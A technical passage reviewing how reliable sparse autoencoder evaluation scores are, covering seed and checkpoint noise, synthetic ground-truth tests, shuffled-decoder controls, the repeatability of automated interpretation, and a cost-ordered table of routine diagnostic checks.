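Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 checkpoints to see how scores change during training. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active features. Most scores rose, but SCR and TPP with 500 features fell for all four SAEs. SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at its standard setting of ten features. The steeper of these two declines was 0.065 per billion tokens. Over the 1.4 billion tokens after warm-up, this comes to about 0.09, roughly three times the minimum reliable difference for that score.

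A score that falls during training may still be reliable, because training can make an SAE worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had seen training move an SAE away from the true features when its L0 was too low. But sae-probes, RAVEL's "disentangle" score and automated interpretation all rose over the same checkpoints, so a real decline in quality is less likely.

Researchers more often need to compare SAEs that differ in one setting. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka variants, which differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, with three seeds per variant. The audit divided the variation in each score into three parts and calculated the share that came from the choice of variant:

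$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. On the real SAEs, it exceeded 0.20 for only seven of the 34 scores. Three of these were closely related measures of reconstruction, and one was the fraction of live features. The others were sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's "disentangle" score. For the disentangle score, the training seed mattered as much as the variant.

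For nine scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, a different variant came out best with each of the three seeds. If the winners were random, this would happen for about 13 of the 34 scores, so nine is not surprising, but someone who trained each variant once could not have noticed the inconsistency. Different scores also gave different rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Sparse probing with one feature even partly reversed the ranking of the variants given by sparse probing with ten.

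Some of the checkpoint variation was real improvement during training, which lowers the calculated share. The individual shares are also imprecise because there were only three seeds.

### Testing the scores where the true features are known

Reconstruction separated the variants best, but a precise score can still measure the wrong thing. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to reduce the remaining error, had the highest explained variance but recovered the true features poorly. Increasing the overlap between the true directions raised these SAEs' explained variance and lowered their recovery, because they used the accidental overlap to improve the reconstruction.

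Researchers could see this only because SynthSAEBench generates activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. It makes each activation in four steps:

1. Choose which features are active. The most common has a probability of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005, and some tend to occur together.
2. Apply a hierarchy to about two thirds of the features. A "golden retriever" feature, say, can be active only if "dog" is, and only one breed can be active at a time.
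3. Give each active feature a random strength, scaled by the strength of its parent.
4. Add up the directions, multiplied by their strengths, and a constant offset.

On average, 34 features are active. SAEs trained on these data have only 4,096 features because dictionaries for language models are probably also smaller than the number of true features.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five kinds on these activations and wrote synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might ask whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. The audit then compared each score with how closely the decoder directions matched the true ones:

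| Score | Rank correlation with recovery, few features | Rank correlation with recovery, many features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combined concepts (1 or 16 features) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10 or 500 features) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500 features) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

At its standard setting, TPP had no relation to recovery. It tracked recovery better (0.42) in the intended negative control, where the tasks used rare features that the SAEs were too small to represent. SCR did well with ten features but ranked the SAEs in nearly reverse order with 500.

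The audit also included an SAE that was perfect by construction, with the true directions in its decoder and the right activations. SCR with ten features scored it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing passed most of the tests, but its scores were close to the maximum, which left little room to distinguish better SAEs. With 16 features and single-feature concepts, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

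Chanin adds that the correlation between SCR and recovery changed from 0.90 to −0.10 with other versions of the synthetic data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each version had only five trained SAEs. With five items, rank correlations between unrelated quantities have a standard deviation of 0.5.

The features in the synthetic data are linear directions by construction, so failure is stronger evidence than success, as in other synthetic tests of SAEs. The data also cannot be used to test RAVEL or automated interpretation, because both need real language. The training tests used only Gemma-2-2B, but the evaluation noise followed a similar pattern on SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

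### A broken SAE that scores perfectly well

One of Chanin's controls was an SAE with a shuffled decoder. Shuffling leaves each feature active on the same inputs but makes it add another feature's direction to the reconstruction. Amplifying the SAE's "French" feature would therefore push the model in an arbitrary direction.

Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features and evaluated it on a reduced set of tasks. A third SAE had random weights and the same L0:

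| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL "disentangle" | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing, automated interpretation and sae-probes use only the encoder's output, so they could not detect the shuffle, even though sae-probes was the most reliable score in the audit. SCR did detect it, although Chanin advises against using SCR to compare SAEs. TPP also fell, but its standard deviation on the original SAE was 0.029, so a single run might not have shown the difference clearly.

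Reconstruction error would also expose a shuffled decoder, so a user who checks both reconstruction and probing would catch this fault. But a high probing score alone does not show what a feature does when someone amplifies it.

Statisticians improved R-hat through similar tests, in which they deliberately spoiled one chain and R-hat stayed near 1, missing the problem. They could draw from a known distribution, so they knew what a sound chain looked like. With a real language model, researchers can deliberately break an SAE but can't build a perfect one for comparison.

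### Why descriptions earn different scores each time

Automated interpretation can give trained and random networks similar average scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single feature's score is repeatable. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with up to 267 features per test. They varied one choice at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the language model that writes the description, and the wording of the description.

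They compared four ways of scoring a description of a feature. In *simulation*, a language model uses the description to predict how strongly the feature is active, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the feature's actual activations. In *detection*, the model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the marked tokens are the tokens that activate the feature. *Purity* measures whether strong activations occur only with the described concept.

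Their measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across repeats. Like R-hat, the ICC compares variation between groups with variation within them, but in this case the groups are features and the user wants them to differ. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The results for Pythia were:

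| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Some variation between corpora is legitimate, since a feature for programming terms will rarely activate on Wikipedia. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text. The draw of examples also made a large difference, although it should make none. For one feature, five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that the descriptions agree therefore cannot replace repeating the scoring.

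An average score can stay stable even when the scores of individual features do not. If two features score 0.9 and 0.5 on one draw and 0.5 and 0.9 on the next, the average is 0.7 both times. Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, although the ICC was only 0.18. This also explains why Chanin found automated interpretation so repeatable. That score is an average over 1,000 features, so even if each feature's score varied by 0.1, the average would vary by only about 0.003.

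On Pythia, however, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws. If the features' scores had varied independently, the average over 239 features would have moved by only about 0.02, so something that affected all the features together must have changed, perhaps the passages used for scoring. A shared shift lowers the ICC even if the features keep their order. But the order changed too. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict.

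To compare the sources of variation, van der Ben and colleagues fitted an additive model with a random effect for each choice and for the type of SAE. On Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance in simulation scores in their table (59% in their text), the corpus for 38% and the type of SAE for 2%. Together, the four choices accounted for more variance than the type of SAE for every score on both language models. Readers therefore cannot attribute a difference in scores between two papers to the SAEs if the papers use different text or examples. The estimates are approximate because the researchers did not test every combination of choices and compared only three types of SAE.

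Researchers have recommended a routine check based on several independent draws. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the overlap between the top features is at least twice what chance predicts. The overlap threshold is very lenient. With 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so scores could meet it with lists that share an average of only 0.8. Five draws on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours. The researchers also want papers to report the corpus, how the examples were chosen, the number of draws, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability.

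### Scoring features without descriptions

A low score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that its description is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, remove the description. In *intruder detection*, a judge sees five short passages, four that activate the feature and one that does not, and must find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

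Human judges were right 64% of the time on 105 features from a small language model, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the feature's strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The correlation was only 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, so the choice of judge matters. The human judges were the researchers themselves. They typically saw 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature, so each feature's score has a standard error of about 0.12.

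A version that takes less compute, *example embedding*, uses a small model to turn passages into vectors and checks whether those that activate the feature are closer to one another than to other passages. Its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the human scores before Paulo and Belrose trained the small model for the task, and 0.78 afterward. They trained it on features that had already done well on fuzzing and detection, so the method is not wholly independent of written descriptions.

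Paulo and Belrose's results also make it harder to choose between the older scores. Fuzzing had a correlation of 0.77 with human intruder detection, and detection had only 0.48, whereas van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable score and fuzzing unreliable. If the errors in two scores are independent, their correlation cannot exceed the square root of either score's reliability. A correlation of 0.77 therefore requires fuzzing to have a reliability of at least 0.59, well above the 0.35 it reached across draws on Pythia. Paulo and Belrose used 100 prompts per feature, which may have made their fuzzing scores more repeatable.

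Neither of the new methods uses the decoder, so an SAE with a shuffled decoder would score as well as the original. A feature active on a single word should also be easy to recognise with either method, whether it comes from a trained network or a random one.

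## Which checks should run every time, and what should a warning trigger?

Stan automatically checks every model for convergence problems. Interpretability researchers have proposed similar routines, but users still have to assemble most checks themselves.

### Four proposals for routine practice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the broadest proposal. It asks researchers to report six things:

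1. The target, meaning the behaviour, the inputs, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error.
2. The error that remains with the best explanation found. If it is large, that kind of explanation may be inadequate.
3. Whether the evidence supports one explanation or several equally good ones. If there are several, researchers should report all of them.
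4. The uncertainty, for instance from resampling the data or changing the seed.
5. A comparison with null controls.
6. The scope of the claim, such as whether it is descriptive or causal, and which alternatives remain.

Researchers may choose which questions to ask, but asking fewer cannot make an explanation unique. In the small network where nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, leaving out an intervention may increase the number of circuits that pass but never reduces it.

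Korznikov and colleagues propose a narrower protocol for developers of new kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE). The developer trains the three frozen designs on the same data, preferably with several seeds if resources allow, and compares them with the new SAE on every score that is supposed to show meaningful features. The developer then considers the gap on each score separately instead of combining the gaps into a single verdict.

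For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the overlap across bootstrap datasets and how much the circuit's error varies, justify their settings, and test whether the circuit changes with the strength of the intervention. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the fourth proposal, which is to report reconstruction together with agreement between seeds and a test against known features or a practical task.

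All four proposals call for repeated analyses and none treats one score as sufficient, but each leaves gaps. The recommendations for circuits include no null control, so a method that always returned the same general-purpose components would look stable. The frozen designs all use the trained network, so they cannot show whether a feature comes from the text or from the network's training. None of the four lists mentions dead features, absorption or an L0 that is too low.

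Only Méloux and colleagues suggest a pass mark, tentatively an overlap of 0.8. In their bootstrap tests, only the one-connection circuit reached it. They advise publishing lower-scoring circuits with a caveat.

### What the software reports

A good warning gives the value, the limit and a likely meaning. An example warning in Stan's guide reports an E-BFMI of 0.2786, compares it with the limit of 0.3 and adds that the sampler may be exploring the distribution poorly. The guide also treats some warnings as more serious than others. Divergent transitions and a high R-hat cast doubt on the results, whereas reaching the limit on steps per iteration mainly affects speed. Stan's `diagnose` command prints a separate line for each check.

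SAE libraries record useful metrics but leave users to judge which values signal a problem. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens library, advises users to log every real training run to Weights & Biases, a service that plots training metrics. The logs include sparsity, squared error, dead features and explained variance. Users have to switch the logging on, and the guide sets no thresholds for a warning on these four metrics. It does suggest remedies for some symptoms, such as increasing a setting called the bandwidth if L0 is not falling by the end of training with one version of JumpReLU.

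In another library, *dictionary_learning*, Marks, Karvonen and Mueller count a feature as alive if it is active on at least one of 8,192 random tokens. By this standard, only 12–45% of the features in each of their published SAEs for Pythia-70M are alive. But a feature active on one token in 10,000 would look dead in 44% of such samples, so many of the features that look dead may just be rare.

The same release shows how misleading loss recovered can be. One SAE for an attention layer raised the model's loss by 0.02, and one for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, raised it by 0.55. Their loss recovered was almost the same, at 93% and 94%, because the metric compares each increase with the increase from replacing the same activations with zeros, which is only about 0.3 for that attention output and about 9 for the residual stream.

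Nous Research's guide to SAELens sets targets of fewer than 5% dead features, explained variance above 90%, an L0 of 50–200 and 80–95% of the loss recovered. These are conventions, and the 80% minimum for loss recovered is lenient, as the calculation for GPT-2 small showed.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that draws a graph of how features lead to a model's output. It uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a feedforward block's output from its input. The graph contains error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. If much of the influence comes from these nodes, the graph may have missed an important mechanism. Users can calculate a score for this, but they have to decide how much error is too much and run the interventions that would test their interpretation.

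The library needs only one prompt, which makes it easy to use but leaves nothing to resample. People can also run it without code on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The interface shows the examples that activate each feature most strongly, the evidence most likely to make a feature look meaningful.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* comes with the circuitry package, which formally tests whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it has unnecessary parts. Circuits that the researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria well, while circuits that others had discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

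Published reports on SAEs often rely on metrics that training already produces. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, names average L0 and fidelity as the simplest metrics it tracks. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* lists explained variance, L0, the share of live features and the model's loss for each layer. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI went further by testing whether their SAEs recovered features they expected to find. L0 and fidelity can be measured without a null control or a second seed, so they provide little evidence about whether a particular feature would survive either test. A laboratory that cites a feature as evidence about a model's safety should report the results of both tests.

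### The checks in order of cost

Checks that take little time or compute should run first, because if one fails, the more demanding checks may be unnecessary. In the table, "convention" marks thresholds without a known false alarm rate.

| Cost | Check | Failure it can catch | Threshold | Action after a warning | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Size of the mean activation relative to the spread ($\gamma$) | Features that a constant offset kills | None; use the predicted death rate | Centre the activations | Features that the sparsity penalty kills |
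| Before training | Effective rank | Features that a few dominant directions crowd out | About 2% of the dimensions, seen in affected layers | Rescale the directions and compare | Features that die later in training |
| Logged during training | Dead count and density histogram | Unused or ultra-rare features | 5% dead (convention) | Count over more text, then change the training recipe | Live features with the wrong meaning |
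| Logged during training | Explained variance at a stated L0 | Lost information | 0.90 (convention) | Test whether the error is predictable; if so, try a wider SAE | Wrong features that reconstruct well |
| Logged during training | Rise in the model's loss | Loss of information the model uses | 80% of loss recovered (convention) | Report the rise itself and retrain if it is too large for the purpose | Similar outputs by a different route |
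| One extra run | Error on new text | Text unlike the training data | More than 1% of tokens above the usual 99th percentile | Retrain on matching text | Loss of a small but important feature |
| One extra run | Same score with a shuffled decoder | A score that ignores what features do | The score should fall | Add an intervention | Faults in the encoder |
| One extra run | Same analysis on a random network | A finding that does not depend on training | A gap larger than the score's noise | Attribute the finding to the text or architecture | Which individual features are spurious |
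| Several reruns | Frozen dictionaries | A score that needs little learning | None; compare each score | Stop using that score as evidence | Wrong features that training did learn |
| Several reruns | New seeds | Accidents of one run | Similarity of 0.7 (convention) | Name only features that recur | Errors that all runs share |
| Several reruns | Several values of L0 | Mixed features | Lowest overlap with the inputs | Use that L0 | Genuine features that overlap |
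| Several reruns | Circuits from resampled prompts | Dependence on the sample | Overlap of 0.8 (convention) | Report how often each connection appears | Bias that all the prompts share |
| Planted ground truth | Synthetic activations | A method that misses known features | None | Change the method or its settings | Real activations with another structure |
| Planted ground truth | Labelled concepts, such as first letters | Absorption | None | Avoid claims that a concept is absent | Concepts without labels |

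### One SAE from start to finish

Suppose a user wants to know whether a chat model has a feature for legal threats, and plans to train a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token.

Before training, the user measures a $\gamma$ of 5. According to Simon and colleagues' formula, about 96% of the features would never reach the top 64 at the start. The user centres the activations, which brings $\gamma$ close to zero and removes this cause of dead features.

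During training, a count over 8,192 tokens shows 40% of the SAE's features as dead, eight times the conventional limit. Over 10 million tokens the figure is 3%, so the first count was a false alarm. Explained variance is 0.92. The loss rises by 0.30, which reduces the average probability of the correct token to 74% of its original value. The SAE meets all the usual targets, but the user should still report the increase in loss.

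None of these numbers shows that the features are right. Delisle and Tan proved that if all the activations lie along one direction in a space of at least three dimensions, infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct them perfectly. The features of two such SAEs can be arbitrarily dissimilar. For example, if each SAE uses a pair of features tilted 80 degrees away from that direction, and the two pairs tilt along perpendicular axes, the cosine similarity between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other is only $\cos^2 80° \approx 0.03$.

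The feature descriptions score 0.81 on average, compared with 0.79 for an SAE trained on a random network. The gap is probably real, since differences above 0.016 were reliable for this score in Chanin's repeated evaluations, but it is too small for the average to support a claim about one feature. The user therefore tests the feature's effect and finds that amplifying the feature makes the model write more legal threats than amplifying any of 19 randomly chosen features by the same amount. That gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, provided the user chose the feature before seeing the result.

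The best frozen dictionary scores 0.69 on sparse probing and the trained SAE scores 0.72. This gap of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary when comparing two single evaluations, so the user drops the probing score as evidence.

The legal-threat feature recurs with both new seeds. By the formula for repeated successes, this shows with 95% confidence only that its probability of reappearing is above 22%. In one rerun, the decoder directions have a similarity of 0.92, but the activations have a similarity of only 0.70. If the two features are equally strong overall, Li's layer error is $2 - 2(0.92)(0.70) \approx 0.71$, far above the limit of 0.25. The direction came back but was active on different text, so the user should not describe exactly which passages the model treats as legal threats.

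In the planted ground truth check, the method runs with the same settings on synthetic data and finds 45% of the known features, mostly common ones. The user therefore cannot treat a missing blackmail feature as evidence that the model does not represent blackmail.

Results on planted features can be much worse than this. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on data with 256 known features. The reconstruction error was close to its minimum, but only 0.42% of the possible matches occurred. The SAEs used 10 to 28 times as many active features as the data contained, although this count included very weak activations. The researchers could have detected the problem from L0, but only because they knew its correct value.

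After the checks, the user can report a direction that promotes legal threats in this model and appeared in both reruns. The description should mention the reruns and the unstable boundary, but should not present the feature as part of a complete list of the model's concepts.

### Alarm load and the cost of following up

Checking thousands of features produces many false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 1% of sound features, a dictionary of 16,384 sound features will produce about 164 false alarms. Five independent checks with the same error rate would flag about 800 features at least once.

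The flags are also hard to interpret when real problems are rare. Suppose 1% of the features are spurious and the check catches 80% of them. It will correctly flag about 131 features and wrongly flag about 162, so more than half of the flags will be false. Reviewing all the flags at five minutes each would take a person about 24 hours.

One solution is to use the number of flags as an alarm for the whole dictionary. If the features were independent, the count would typically fall within about 13 of 164 by chance, so 400 flags would clearly indicate a problem. Real features are correlated, which makes the count vary more, and a random network or repeated runs could show how much more.

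Another option is to check only the features the user intends to report. With 20 features, the expected number of false flags is 0.2. This works if the user chose the features for reasons unrelated to the check. If the user chose the 20 highest-scoring features in the dictionary, the user should compare them with the 20 highest-scoring features from a null control.

A strict correction for every feature takes a lot of compute because Bonferroni requires a p-value below about 0.000003. If the user pools the scores of all the features in each null SAE, 20 null SAEs are just enough to reach that level.

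Training uses the most compute. Each SAE takes 12 GPU-hours, so adding the three frozen designs of Korznikov and colleagues to one trained SAE takes another 36 GPU-hours. Running all four designs with three seeds each takes 144 GPU-hours. If training time rose in proportion to the number of features, a single rerun of a 16-million-feature dictionary on the same amount of text would take about 2,600 GPU-hours.

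Smaller trial SAEs can replace some of these reruns, for instance to find the tokens that a large SAE will reconstruct badly. But they would probably overstate agreement between seeds, which tends to be lower in larger dictionaries. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that resampling the data for a finished SAE can reuse stored activations, so it needs no training.

### When a check becomes a training target

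A check loses much of its value as a warning when developers train the SAE to pass it. Using a revival loss, for example, trains the SAE to have a low dead count. Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs* describes a revival loss that acts on every feature with no activity in the current batch. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, a feature active on one token in 10,000 would be inactive in about two thirds of batches, so the loss would often act on features that are rare but healthy.

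Trying to reduce one warning sign can also cause another problem. *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* describes SAEs with a spike of features that were active too often. The developers had resampled dead features at step 90,000 of 100,000 and speculated, with very low confidence, that the revived features had not had time to settle.

One failure can improve the score for another. Karvonen and colleagues first found little feature absorption in ReLU SAEs. After they improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any kind they tested, and they concluded that the earlier result probably came from a large number of dead features. Users should check the number of dead features before they interpret an absorption score.

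Circuit discovery could have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future methods could favour connections whose importance varies little between examples. This might produce better circuits, but their overlap across bootstrap datasets would no longer be independent evidence of quality. Researchers would need another test, such as comparing the circuits' effects with those of a circuit for a different task.

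Many Stan users similarly respond to divergent transitions by raising a setting called `adapt_delta`, which makes the sampler take smaller steps. Stan's guide recommends changing the model instead and raising `adapt_delta` only as a last resort. It also suggests returning to the default settings during diagnosis, because more divergences can help locate the problem. SAE developers could likewise do one short run without the revival loss and use its dead count to see how much the loss had been hiding.

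### Are task-specific baselines a better test?

Users may stop thinking once they have ticked every item on a fixed checklist. Korznikov and colleagues answered yes to a conference checklist's question about error bars, and their appendix does contain them, but the interpretability scores in their headline comparison, 0.87 and 0.90, came from single runs. A checklist is also never complete, since Matsui Smola proved that any finite set of convergence checks can miss a failure. A threshold that suits one model may also be wrong for another.

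Smith and colleagues instead favour testing whether the SAE helps with a task that someone can describe without mentioning interpretability, and comparing it with a well-built alternative. When they did this for detecting harmful requests, a linear probe outperformed the SAE. They argue that if SAEs were a large advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

This test has a practical advantage over the checks in the table because it measures what the user wants from the tool. An SAE with high explained variance and few dead features is still a poor choice for a monitor if a simple probe catches more harmful requests.

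But a loss to a baseline is hard to interpret. Marks argues that it can mean the task was easier than people thought. He and his colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks thinks this makes the experiment less impressive but does not show that the SAE found the wrong features. He also doubts that interpretability is most useful for classification, and sees more value in cases where developers know of an unwanted influence on a model but have no labelled data that isolates it.

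Comparisons with baselines also need error estimates. Responding to the pragmatic view, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a test of usefulness can still give a false positive if it has no null control and no measure of uncertainty. An SAE that beats a probe by 0.01 on one set of prompts might lose to it on the next.

Which of the two kinds of test to run depends on the claim. Showing that an SAE is useful for detecting harmful requests requires comparing it with a baseline, but the features need not be ones the model itself represents. Showing that the model itself represents legal threats in a certain direction requires null controls, reruns and interventions, even if the direction has no practical use.

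Exploratory work needs less checking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that only generates hypotheses from its reporting rules, and Stan's guide accepts looser limits early in a project. Smith and colleagues had one exploratory success, when their SAE probes quickly led them to misleading patterns in their own training data. They could confirm those patterns by reading the data, so the features did not need to reappear with another seed.
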